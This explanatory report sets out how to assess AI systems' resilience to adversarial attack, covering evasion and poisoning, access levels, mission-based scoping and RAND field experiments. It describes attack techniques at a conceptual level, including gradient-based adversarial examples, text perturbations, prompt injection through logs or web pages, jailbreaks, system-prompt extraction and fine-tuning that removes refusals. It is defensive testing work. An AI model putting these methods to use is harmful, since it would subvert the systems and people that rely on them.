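# Evaluating the resilience of AI systems to adversarial attack: general criteria for counter-AI assessments

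## What a counter-AI assessment is

A counter-AI assessment tests how an AI system performs when someone deliberately attacks it, and how much defences help. The term comes from US defence research. People have long used camouflage, disguise and forgery to defeat human observers. *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Bastian, 2022), a briefing from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, describes attacks on AI as countermeasures with similar goals, engineered to defeat a machine. The definition also covers civilian systems that have adversaries, such as a bank's fraud detector or a chatbot that reads email from strangers.

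Testers call what they assess the "system under test". It may be the model alone, or include the sensors that feed the model, the data pipeline, the surrounding software and the person who acts on the output.

### Models, weights and gradients

For decades, most AI consisted of rules that people wrote. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls this procedural AI and says that standard software testing is enough for it. In machine learning, developers instead set up a process in which a model learns a procedure from a large number of examples, with corrective feedback when its output is wrong.

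A model in this sense is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Vision models may have hundreds of millions of weights, and language models may have billions. A single weight rarely has a clear meaning, so a tester cannot inspect the weights the way a reviewer reads code.

Write the model as $f_w$, where $w$ stands for all the weights, $x$ for an input such as a photograph and $y$ for the correct answer. A loss function $L(f_w(x), y)$ gives a number for how wrong the output is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, $\nabla_w L$, is a list of slopes: for each weight, how fast the loss rises if that weight goes up a little. Training repeats one small step over and over:

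$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla_w L$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Each step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the current examples. When training ends, developers usually freeze the weights and put the model to use, and from then on inputs go in and outputs come out without further learning. (Some systems do keep learning in use, which leaves their training open to attack for as long as they run.)

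An attacker can target an AI system during training or use. A poisoning attack tampers with the training data or the model so that the model later misbehaves. An evasion attack changes an input until the output is wrong, without altering the trained model. Extraction and inversion attacks probe a model to copy it or to recover its training data.

Evasion is the easiest of these attacks to illustrate because, like training, it uses gradients of the loss. The attacker holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, and shifts the input slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The result is an adversarial example, which is an input altered, often very slightly, to make a model fail.

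A toy model multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels (on a scale from 0 to 1) by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and outputs "vehicle" if the total is above zero. One photograph scores 0.5. An attacker then changes every pixel by 0.01, too little for most people to notice, lowering the pixels with positive weights and raising those with negative ones. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1, to −0.5, so the model no longer outputs "vehicle".

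Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on this model because the individual changes mostly cancel. The typical shift in the total is $0.0001 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved. For small changes to the input, many real networks behave enough like a simple sum for the same attack to work.

Adversarial attacks also work on physical objects. Route Fifty's *Hardening algorithms against adversarial AI* (2018) describes a turtle whose surface texture MIT researchers had altered so that a classifier consistently identified it as a rifle. RAND, the US research organisation, points out that an adversary is unlikely to be able to inject noise directly into somebody else's remote sensor. Physical attacks matter for assessment because it is easier to put a coloured sticker in front of the lens.

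### How it differs from other tests

An ordinary accuracy test measures the share of examples unseen in training that the model gets right. This is an average over whatever the test set contains, and an attacker has no interest in the average. In the toy model above, the attack would succeed on every photograph that scores between 0 and 1 even if accuracy on untouched photographs were perfect. An assessment should therefore include clean performance, meaning performance on the same task with no attack, as a baseline but not as a substitute for results under attack.

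Tests of natural variation come closer to a counter-AI assessment. They measure how a system performs in fog, at dusk, with a dirty lens or in a region missing from the training data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled systems, calls for an independent test set that developers never see and that includes new kinds of examples to show robustness to changing conditions. That test is demanding, but natural conditions are not chosen using knowledge of the model's weights, as an attack can be. As the factor of 100 between noise and attack in the toy model shows, a system can withstand a lot of random disturbance and still fail under a much smaller disturbance that someone has chosen. Bastian observed in 2022 that most AI developers who consider resilience at all focus on expected input, not on hostile data or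 probing.

According to an article from AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, defence and security systems cannot count on such carefully built inputs being rare, because adversaries have the time, energy and ability to build them. One could argue that they will be rare for everyday products. The two kinds of test still belong together. If a detector misses a vehicle that carries a hostile printed patch, the tester needs to know whether it would also have missed the vehicle under a patch with an arbitrary pattern.

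Conventional cybersecurity testing checks for ways into a system, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords and badly configured networks, but evasion needs none of these. Writing in The Cipher Brief in 2025, a former head of digital transformation at the CIA imagined a pattern on a vehicle that leads a drone's vision system to classify the vehicle as civilian infrastructure. Ordinary security monitoring would not detect this attack, because the attacker would not have broken into the system or changed its code.

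AI flaws also differ from software vulnerabilities. A software vulnerability sits in a particular version of a program, so security teams can number it, publish it and patch it. In *Response to the NIST RFI on an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, written for the US standards institute, Kratkiewicz, Staheli and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory wanted a similar catalogue for AI but expected it to be hard to build. A weakness may depend on the data and process used to train a model, so two copies of the same code trained on different data might not share it.

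The border with cybersecurity is nevertheless blurry, because an intruder who breaks into a database can use the access to poison training data. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a set of slides for a programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, defines the scope by an attack's effect rather than its route. An attack is in scope if it makes the AI go wrong, whether through hacking, jamming or a crafted input. Using AI to help break into an ordinary network is out of scope. This seems the right definition, because one based on route would leave out a model poisoned by means of a stolen password, which its owner would surely want to know about.

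### Robustness and resilience

The title of Bastian's 2022 briefing promises an evaluation of "resiliency", and the word has two meanings in this field.

The briefing describes resilient AI systems as "robust and secured against identified methods of adversarial attack." The abstract on the website of CSIAC, the defence information centre that hosted the talk, says only "secure and robust". Resilience is the umbrella term here, but an earlier survey from Lincoln Laboratory, *AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues, 2019), grouped explainability, metrics, verification, security, policy and ethics under "robust AI". Bastian's diagram three years later has nearly the same list under "resilient AI".

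The April 2024 testing guide from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office distinguishes robustness, the ability to hold up under attack, from resilience, the ability to recover afterwards.

The difference between robustness and resilience affects what a tester has to measure. Suppose two detectors normally find 90% of vehicles. Under attack, the first drops to 80% for three weeks, until someone notices and retrains it. The second drops to 40%, but an alarm goes off within a minute and a human operator takes over. The first is more robust, and the second is more resilient in the 2024 guide's sense. Which one an owner should prefer depends on what can go wrong in a minute at 40% and in three weeks at 80%. Counting errors on altered images would measure the drop in detection but not the recovery. To measure recovery, a tester has to continue the test after performance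 drops and include the people and procedures around the model. Kratkiewicz and colleagues outline a process of detecting the attack, responding (perhaps by taking the system offline or switching to a backup) and then recovering, which after a poisoning attack may mean retraining on cleaned data.

This report uses *robustness* to mean how well a system maintains its performance during an attack or disturbance. *Resilience in the broad sense* is the ability to keep doing the job despite attack, which includes robustness, detection and recovery. *Resilience in the narrow sense* is recovery after an attack.

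The word "identified" in Bastian's definition limits the claim to attacks that somebody has already described. This limit is justified, since no test can cover attacks nobody has thought of, but it means that a verdict of "resilient" can become outdated as new attacks are discovered.

### Where the term comes from

The term "counter-AI" had appeared in public documents by 2019. Gadepally and colleagues mentioned it in passing that year, listing "malicious or counter-AI technology" among the things that security for AI must address. Bastian's briefing cites another 2019 work, *Future NMI Analysis Study: Counter-AI*, by Streilein and colleagues. Streilein worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and co-led the broader AI study it published that January (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2019), so the term probably spread from the laboratory.

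The following year Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020), including Bastian, introduced a working group on attacks against AI that spanned the US military and intelligence agencies, in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. Shipp and colleagues pointed out that security engineers already had red teams, penetration tests and audits for ordinary systems, and that AI would need counterparts. They judged that researchers had not yet sufficiently investigated how to evaluate the security of AI models, and that most work on defences dealt with the model alone and neglected the pipeline that produces it. By the time of the 2022 briefing, there were worked cases of counter-AI assessment, including a face-recognition experiment.

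The term "counter-AI" has no settled meaning. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress defined it as a kind of attack, covering techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or for learning to manipulate it, in order to subvert that system or a neighbouring one (AGORA archives the relevant section as *Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center*). Bastian's briefing, by contrast, has headings for counter-AI *defences*. The statutory sense best fits the phrase "counter-AI assessment", which then means a test against counter-AI techniques.

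The Pentagon's rules are similarly loose. The Department of Defense manual, in force since 9 December 2024, requires live fire testing of AI-enabled systems to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Its glossary defines extraction as "retrieving specific information or features from data using AI techniques", which is ordinary data processing, not an attack. A test team that followed this definition could meet the extraction requirement without trying to steal a model. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so it does not yet cover systems built on language models.

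Three months after the manual took effect, Bastian, by then a programme manager at DARPA, told prospective contractors that "Operational AI red-teaming does not exist". A red team is a group with permission to act as the adversary, and "operational" means that it attacks real systems in the settings where people use them. One of Bastian's slides compared the six established phases of military cybersecurity testing, which end in a full adversarial assessment, with the AI equivalent. The AI row had three entries, two of which were still at the "conceptualize" stage.

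DARPA used milder words in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), a news release from five days later, which said that no "well-developed capability" existed to assess deployed battlefield systems, and on its programme page, which refers to "a limited ability". These versions are easier to defend and fit better with Bastian's earlier work, since people had been running counter-AI assessments for some years, mostly in laboratories where the researchers controlled the data and could look inside the model. DARPA found a lack of evidence that the results carry over to the field. So when the Pentagon made these tests compulsory, its research agency did not think anyone had a mature way of running them on deployed systems.

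### The questions an assessment must answer

Almost any system resists some adversarial attacks and fails under others, so the statement "the system resists adversarial attack" is too vague to be a finding. Gadepally and colleagues proposed describing an attack along three dimensions: the adversary's access to the system, the adversary's agenda, and the point in the pipeline where the attack occurs. These dimensions specify the attack but not its outcome. A usable assessment has to answer six questions.

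1. **Who attacks, and what do they want?** Someone who wants to slip one vehicle past a detector and someone who wants its operators to stop trusting it will go about it differently, and a test built around one says little about the other.
2. **With what access?** The toy attack above required every weight. An adversary who can only submit photographs and read the answers has to work harder, and one who has never touched the system has to guess.
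3. **By which attacks?** A result covers the attacks the testers tried, at the strength they tried them.
4. **With what loss?** The loss can be in the model's accuracy or in the mission. Gadepally and colleagues found reasonable measures for individual components and a major gap where measures for the whole system should be.
5. **Against which defence?** A defence may do well against an attacker who is unaware of it and badly against one who has studied it.
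6. **How surely?** Training involves chance, so the same data can yield different models on different runs. Shipp and colleagues cite work on poisoning in which simple changes to the training procedure were enough to make previously successful attacks fail. They concluded that the field needs a uniform attack budget (a common limit on the attacker's effort) and statistical significance, where a single striking example had often been the evidence.

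## Setting the scope from the mission

An assessor has to decide what to test before choosing attacks, starting with the job the system does. The same vehicle detector could count cars for a traffic survey or pick targets for a missile, and an attack that ruins one use may be harmless in the other.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, describes a useful example scenario. Blue is using cameras, imaging radar and receivers that pick up communications to search for a valuable asset that its enemy, Red, wants to keep hidden. AI models search each feed, a fusion system combines their detections, and people review what the system reports.

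### From the mission to a list of tests

The assessor first asks the people who run the mission what decision the system's output will inform and which errors they can tolerate. Precision is the share of reported targets that are real, and recall is the share of real targets that the system reports. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter written for the US Air Force, notes that a targeting system may need high precision even if recall falls, while a surveillance system may need high recall even if precision falls. Blue's search is closer to surveillance, so an attack that lowers recall does the most damage.

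The next part of the scope is the attacker's objective. Red can hide the asset by causing misses, or use decoys to cause false alarms until the reviewers are overwhelmed or stop trusting the system. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), written at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, also distinguishes attackers who will accept any wrong answer from those who need a particular one. Someone hiding from a watchlist only needs the face matcher to fail, but someone travelling on a stolen passport needs it to match them to the passport's owner.

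The assessor then traces the path from sensor to human decision. Bastian draws this path as a chain from sensors and other sources through data conditioning (filtering, organising and routing), algorithms and human-machine teaming to the mission. Drawing the chain for Blue shows that people review only positive detections, which a test of the models alone would not reveal. Reviewers therefore have a chance to catch a decoy but never see a miss.

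Failures can also arise between components. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Nobody had attacked the car. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded her tracking history each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Testing the classifier alone would have shown the wrong labels but not why they were fatal. An attacker who knew about the discarded history would only need to make the software keep changing its label for a pedestrian it had already detected.

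Once the chain is drawn, the assessor marks the points an attacker can reach, which security engineers call the attack surface. For ordinary software, these points include networks, accounts and suppliers. For a learned model, they also include its training data, any later retraining, and whatever is in front of its sensors. The National Academies committee thought the most likely way to reach an AI component was through ordinary cyber weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues excluded that route from their scenario, reasoning that Red would first have to break into Blue's network, where it could do more destructive things than alter pixels. Red therefore had to change the asset itself or the signals it sent.

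Finally, the assessor estimates the impact of a wrong output. In Blue's search, a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while a miss may cause the whole mission to fail. Because there are no agreed metrics, Berghoff and colleagues suggest grading the impact as low, medium or high. This scale is crude but enough to rank candidate tests. Each candidate test combines a point the attacker can reach, an objective and an impact grade, for example "pattern painted on the asset, to cause a miss, high impact".

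### Two missions from the 2022 briefing

Bastian's briefing examines two missions. One is analysing the information environment to support military information operations, which try to influence foreign audiences. Analysts want to know what a population thinks, how it behaves and how propaganda affects it. AI tools collect public material on a large scale, summarise it, identify people and organisations, model the target populations and display the results.

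The adversary wants to confuse the analysts and to run its own influence campaign without anyone detecting it or tracing it back. These objectives need different tests. A tester would measure confusion by how far summaries and sentiment estimates shift, and concealment by whether analysts still find a campaign that the tester knows is there.

Nearly everything the system reads comes from outside, in training as well as in use, so an adversary can reach its data by posting. Bastian lists small edits to text, such as extra spaces, deleted characters, look-alike letters and substituted words, along with automated fake accounts that mask who is behind a campaign. A human reader would notice many of the misspellings. But the analysts work from summaries and displays, and may never open the altered posts. (Spell checking removes much of this problem, cutting attacks by 74% on Bastian's figures.)

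Hostile activity may look much like normal traffic, so collected data lacks reliable labels. A tester can add hostile posts of known origin to a copy of the data, but the result then depends on how realistic those posts are. An adversary may also know almost nothing about the model, which makes it hard for the adversary to build a substitute model for preparing attacks, and hard for the tester to judge how good a substitute to allow.

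The second mission is detecting malicious activity on a computer network. The chain has five stages: sensors collect data, software picks out streams of interest, AI tools generate unranked alerts, other tools rank the alerts by severity, and a human analyst receives the ranked list with suggested actions.

An intruder wants to give the defenders a false map of their network or to work undetected. The detectors compare traffic with a baseline of normal activity, and the intruder can contribute to that baseline. Bastian describes an attacker who first adds odd variations to normal traffic so that the later attack doesn't stand out. The attacker can also learn which behaviour produces high-risk alerts and avoid it, which may lower an alert's rank without suppressing it. If the system raises 2,000 alerts a day and the analyst has time to review only the top 50, an alert pushed from 40th place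 to 400th will go unseen. A test that only checks whether the detector fired would still count this as a successful defence.

Berghoff and colleagues point out that attackers have little reason to keep their changes to network traffic imperceptible, because people rarely inspect it directly. A test plan for this mission should therefore allow large, noticeable changes. Testing is still difficult because network data goes out of date quickly, so testers have to collect or generate it afresh. Commercial products may also be closed to them, and heavy preprocessing makes the models hard to imitate. An intruder already on the network can also combine attacks on the AI with many conventional ones.

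### When the defender is an agent

In Bastian's second case, the AI gives advice and a person acts. The US Army now wants to automate the action as well. Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* reproduces the Army's 2026 call for an "Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node", or IRON. This system of AI agents would read security alerts, separate real threats from false positives, and carry out defensive actions such as isolating a machine or blocking traffic. It would have to record every action in an audit trail.

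According to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (August 2026), the agents' commands cover seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. Administrators must be able to set confidence thresholds for each level of response, stop pending higher-tier actions within seconds with a "master kill switch", and undo the agents' commands. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, voiced concern that the agents could become targets themselves: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed."

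Automatic action changes the scope. In 2022 the intruder aimed to stay unnoticed. Against IRON, an adversary might instead make a healthy machine look like the source of an attack so that the agents isolate it. A false positive could then mean losing a working system, possibly in the middle of an operation, rather than just wasting an analyst's time. If the agents use language models, an attacker may be able to redirect them with instructions hidden in a log entry or file name, which is called prompt injection. An adversary who can trigger alerts can presumably also run up token costs, the charges for text that a model processes, which Sok wanted to keep down.

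The system under test should include the kill switch and the undo function for the same reason. A tester should provoke a wrong action and measure how long administrators take to notice, halt and reverse it. Even if they can stop pending actions within seconds, a block already in force stays in place until they undo it, and undoing it does not restore whatever failed in the meantime.

The human role is also changing. In *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), another DefenseScoop report, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank describes how Army Cyber Command brings in agents that its own task force builds. The agents first operate in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. People then check their work on the live network and retrain them before the next task, and the command gradually loosens the guardrails. Eubank said that none of the agents had strayed so far,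 which is encouraging about accidents but is little evidence about agents under attack. A test run while people check each task does not cover the same agent after those checks are removed, so assessors should revisit the scope each time the command loosens the guardrails.

### What carries over to other systems

Alongside the two cases, Bastian lists five general considerations, each in a single line. They are sensible, but so brief that the assessor has to work out how they change a test plan.

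Bastian calls a "strong mission interface" necessary. In practice, the mission's owners should help write the attacker's objectives and the failure thresholds, because outsiders will guess them badly. In the first case, only the analysts could say whether a distorted estimate of public sentiment would have changed a decision.

Bastian also thinks that AI systems have enough in common to justify one process, one infrastructure and one set of attack and defence tools. This saves money and makes results easier to compare. Look-alike letters, for instance, can test both a spam filter and a propaganda monitor. But a standard set of tests conflicts with the need to keep tests close to the mission, because it omits attacks that threaten only one mission. A plan could run the standard tests on every system and reserve part of the budget for attacks drawn from the system's own chain.

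Attackers reach some systems mainly through the physical world and others mainly through data. A tester can alter a million text messages overnight, but painting vehicles and flying aircraft over them takes weeks and yields few trials. Bastian proposes generating data by modelling and simulation. Berghoff and colleagues caution that no simulation can account for every viewing angle, temperature and dirty sensor, or reproduce the quirks of individual hardware. A plan for a physically exposed system therefore needs some real trials to check the simulated ones.

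An assessor's access to a system depends partly on whether its suppliers cooperate. A cooperative supplier may hand over weights and training data, while an uncooperative one may leave the tester with only inputs and outputs, or with a substitute for the real system. The tester can then end up with less access than a capable spy would have, and the results will make the product look more resilient than it is. Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, reported that the Army had chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for Project Griffin, a $2.6 million pilot, and that World Wide Technology was working with a third company, Crogl, to connect agents to the tools and data that cyber teams use. An assessor may need cooperation from all three companies, and it is best to secure this before the contracts are signed.

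Bastian's remaining consideration is that "Not all AI systems have strong counter-AI considerations." This must be true, since an adversary would gain little by fooling a tool that sorts a unit's holiday photographs. But Bastian gives no rule for telling which systems do. Zhang and colleagues come closer to one. They would ask whether an adversary wants to interfere with the mission, what it could plausibly do to the AI's output, how the defender could respond, and what resources each side would need.

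### Would a rational attacker bother with the AI?

Asking about cost leads to an argument for testing much less. Berghoff and colleagues think it highly probable that a reasonable attacker who can reach the same goal more cheaply without touching the AI will do so. If the attacker values success at $V$, and route $r$ succeeds with probability $p_r$ at cost $c_r$, the expected gain is

$$G_r = p_r V - c_r$$

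and the attacker takes the route with the largest gain. On this view an assessor can skip the AI wherever some other route clearly wins.

Zhang and colleagues supply the best evidence for this, from experiments on each kind of sensor in their scenario. For the cameras, they drove a Jeep through foliage and high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They designed patches to defeat three object detectors, assuming Red knew everything about the detectors. Patches added digitally to the images cut detection to nearly zero. Printed patches could confuse the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above roughly 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. They estimated that Red would need patches at least the size of football fields at realistic surveillance distances.

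They added that even a patch that worked on 99% of video frames would not hide a moving vehicle. At 30 frames a second, the detector would find it on average every $1/(30 \times 0.01) \approx 3.3$ seconds, often enough to track it. That average still holds if the patch's failures come in runs, but the detections would then be unevenly spaced. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works on one will probably work on the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer than 3.3 seconds at a time.

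For radar, the researchers simulated foot-wide metal corner reflectors, which show up as bright spots. Placing them on vehicles lowered the detector's combined score for finding vehicles and naming their types from 57 to 32 out of 100. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After retraining on images with reflectors, the detector scored 56, so the trick would work only until Blue noticed it, and bright spots attract attention. The team did not test larger reflectors, which they expected could hide a scene completely.

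The audio experiment is most relevant to the attack route that requires the fewest resources. A system that identified Mandarin speakers was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings. A sophisticated attack, which uses the model's internals to compute barely audible noise, reduced accuracy to 70%. Plain static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sophisticated attack, which was designed to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. The RAND team confirmed that the attack could succeed every time on transcription, though it failed when the audio was played into a microphone and sent by radio.

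Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. The evidence is persuasive for patches on vehicles seen from high altitude, but it does not justify leaving AI untested in general. The audio result even supports testing, because static and a lower sampling rate are also attacks on the AI. Cutting the sampling rate by 10% significantly reduced accuracy, and a human listener would not notice the change. The experiment is evidence against a test plan made up only of sophisticated attacks.

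The obstacles that defeated Red were also mostly physical: distance, viewing angle and radio noise. The study left out decoys and digitally delivered attacks. Neither of Bastian's missions has many such physical obstacles. A post with swapped letters reaches the language model exactly as its author typed it, and an intruder's traffic reaches the detector without passing through a camera.

Keeping the model secret also gave little protection in the RAND work. In a separate experiment on small photographs, an attacker with full knowledge of the model cut a classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8%, and one who had to guess at the design and use other training data still cut it to 18%. The researchers warn that their simple, uniform dataset may have made guessing easy. The National Academies committee found that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against defended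 Air Force systems, but acknowledged that an attacker might prepare them on a more accessible model and then use them against the defended one.

The effort an attack takes also changes over time. While the RAND study was under way, other researchers published an attack on speaker recognition that needs only queries to the model and succeeded 70–100% of the time over the air. Zhang and colleagues caution that such tests typically put the loudspeaker next to the microphone in a quiet room, but they thought audio attacks could be nearing operational use. Other routes can also become harder, and Berghoff and colleagues expect attackers to reconsider and target the AI when defenders close off the alternatives.

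The ranking of attack routes can change even when the AI model stays the same. Suppose a fraudster stands to gain $50,000 from a bank. Bribing a clerk costs $10,000 and works 60% of the time, for an expected gain of $20,000. Getting past the bank's fraud model costs $5,000 and works 30% of the time, for an expected gain of $10,000, so the fraudster bribes the clerk. The bank then requires two clerks to approve each transfer. Bribing both costs $20,000 and works 36% of the time, for an expected loss of $2,000, so the fraudster now does better by attacking the fraud model.

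The example also shows that triage by cost is circular. An assessor who skips testing the fraud model because attacking it looks unattractive is relying on the 30% figure, which is a guess that only the test could confirm. If the true figure were 70%, attacking the model would have been worth $30,000 and would have been a better option than bribery from the start.

Triage is still necessary because nobody has the resources to test every system thoroughly. A reasonable compromise is to screen low-ranked systems briefly with attacks that take little effort, and to reserve thorough testing for systems where a wrong output would do serious harm and an attacker needs few steps to reach the system. This fits what Zhang and colleagues recommend, despite their scepticism. They want the Pentagon to replicate published attacks, in simulation or physically, to learn which ones matter. They could not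 reproduce some of the attacks themselves and suspected that the published examples were cherry-picked.

The assessor should record in the plan whatever the assessment leaves out, with a reason and a condition for reopening the decision. For example, an assessor might exclude printed patches because the aircraft fly above 20,000 feet, but should reconsider them if someone installs the same detector on a small drone.

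## How much access the attacker is given

Once an assessor has settled who the adversary is and what they want, the assessor has to state in the plan what the adversary knows about the system and can do to it. Testers call this assumption the access level, and usually describe it with terms such as "black box" and "white box".

With *white-box* access, the attacker can see the model's internals, including its weights and gradients. Bastian lists several ways to get it, such as breaking into the code base, decompiling the software, or working out which open-source components the developers used. The last method may not give full white-box access. If the developers retrained a public model on their own data, the attacker has the original weights but not the final ones.

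That attacker has *grey-box* access, meaning access to part of the internals. Bastian's scheme leaves this level out, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US standards institute NIST publishes as AI 100-2e2025, includes it. Its examples are an attacker who knows the model's architecture (its arrangement of layers and connections) but not its weights, and one who knows both but not the training data.

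With *black-box* access, the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Both a public query interface and a captured device with the model sealed inside provide this access. The owner of an interface can charge for queries, limit them or ban the account, but nobody can stop an attacker from querying a captured device for as long as they like.

With *hidden-box* access, the attacker has no contact with the model and has to guess. Bastian's example is an adversary who predicts how a force conducts surveillance and infers what AI the force is using.

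### Why one label is too coarse

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences and found that they used the same labels for different kinds of attacker. Some "white-box" attackers knew the training data and others did not. One paper used "grey-box" for an attacker who knew almost everything except the training data, while another called such an attacker "white-box". "Black-box" attackers ranged from people with no knowledge and no similar data to people who already had models trained for the same task.

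The NIST taxonomy has not removed the confusion. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge, including the training data, but their section on white-box evasion mentions only architecture and parameters, which could be grey-box access by their definitions. Their black-box category covers both attackers who can query the model and attackers who know nothing, so it includes Bastian's hidden box.

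Papers from 2026 still disagree about what "grey-box" means, including those about people with legitimate access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes an outside evaluator as grey-box if they can see some internals, such as neural activations. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator can see logs, prompts and records of tool use, but no internals.

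It is also unclear whether the "box" in "white-box access" means a single model or the whole system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences, whose layers check in turn for automation, illegitimate accounts, abnormal behaviour and forbidden content. A blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer caught them. A spammer who stole the content classifier's weights would have white-box access to that model but would still have to guess how the rest of the system works.

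### Six components of access

Apruzzese and colleagues would drop labels such as "white-box" and "black-box". They want testers to describe the attacker's knowledge of each part of the system as perfect, limited or zero, and to say whether "access" means reading or writing. Vassilev and colleagues also treat knowledge and capability separately. An assessor who follows this approach specifies six things.

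**Knowledge of the model** covers the architecture, the weights and any preprocessing of the input.

**Knowledge of the data** matters because attackers can use similar data to train a proxy model. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) grade the attacker's data by quantity and by how closely it matches the target's training data. They found no attacks designed for someone with plenty of data that only partly matches, although they thought this was perhaps the most relevant case in practice.

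The attacker should normally have complete **knowledge of the defence**. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, take this rule from cryptography. There it is called Kerckhoffs' principle, and it means that a designer may keep a key secret but should assume that the adversary knows the method. They accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh random noise on each input meets both conditions, but a fixed vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Leaked model weights are hard to replace, because the defender has to train another model, which may share the old one's weaknesses.

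**The number of queries** an attacker can make can be zero. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware writer who wants to evade a victim's classifier but cannot test the malware on it first. Vassilev and colleagues report that when attackers can query a classifier, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade it.

However, query counts are a poor measure of effort. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors. The winning pair used 320 queries and finished on day 42, while a contestant working alone used 608 and finished on day 12. The winners had waited to see how others did, so 42 days overstates their labour, but their low query count depended on considerable expertise.

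**The detail of the outputs** ranges from a label alone to a confidence score for every possible answer. More detail should never hurt an attacker, who can always ignore it. Suya and colleagues adapted an attack to use the top label's score, and it beat the previous best attack that used this score but mostly did worse than one that used only the label. This was because researchers had put much more work into label-only attacks, not because scores made the classifier safer.

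**The power to change things** may extend to inputs, training data or weights. Vassilev and colleagues add source code, and distinguish attackers who control the labels on their poisoned training examples from those who do not. This power and knowledge of the model do not always go together. Someone who posts on a public forum may be contributing to a future training set without knowing anything about the model, while an auditor may be able to read every weight but change none. For robots, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) adds physical proximity, since a printed patch or an adversarial sound has to reach the sensor.

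### Access to language models

For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues list four attacker capabilities: querying the model, controlling resources it reads, controlling its training data and controlling the model itself. These capabilities do not run in order from weak to strong.

A user who controls the prompt can try to jailbreak the model or extract the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text). Some interfaces help an attacker more than others, by letting the user adjust the randomness of the output or see the probability of each word.

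An attacker who controls a web page or email that the model will read can attempt prompt injection, which works because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel. The attacker may never see the model's response, but this form of write access without read access can be enough to cause serious harm. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classifies prompt injection and tool abuse as possible with black-box access, whereas persistent backdoors often require more access.

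A fine-tuning service lets customers train a hosted model further on their own examples, which changes the weights without revealing them. None of the four boxes describes this kind of access. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers use such services to remove a model's refusals.

How much access open weights give an attacker depends on the objective. Anyone can fully control their own copy of the model, which is enough for an attacker who wants it to produce forbidden instructions. An attacker who wants to hijack a company's assistant built on the same weights can use them to prepare the attack, but still has to get text into the assistant's input.

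### What a result at each level supports

Let $A_k$ be the set of all attacks possible at access level $k$, within a fixed limit on how much the attacker may change. The system's true worst-case accuracy at that level is

$$R_k = \min_{a \in A_k} \text{accuracy under } a$$

A white-box attacker who can run the model can also carry out any black-box attack on it, so $R_{\text{white}} \le R_{\text{black}}$. Carlini and colleagues accordingly say that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse. Testers never try every attack, though. They try some subset $T_k$ and measure

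$$\hat{R}_k = \min_{a \in T_k} \text{accuracy under } a \;\ge\; R_k$$

A white-box result approaches the worst case only if the tester's attacks are strong. Sampling error aside, the measured figure is therefore either right or too optimistic. Suppose a detector scores 70% under white-box attack and 50% under black-box attack. The white-box attack must have been poor, because extra knowledge cannot have made the attacker weaker.

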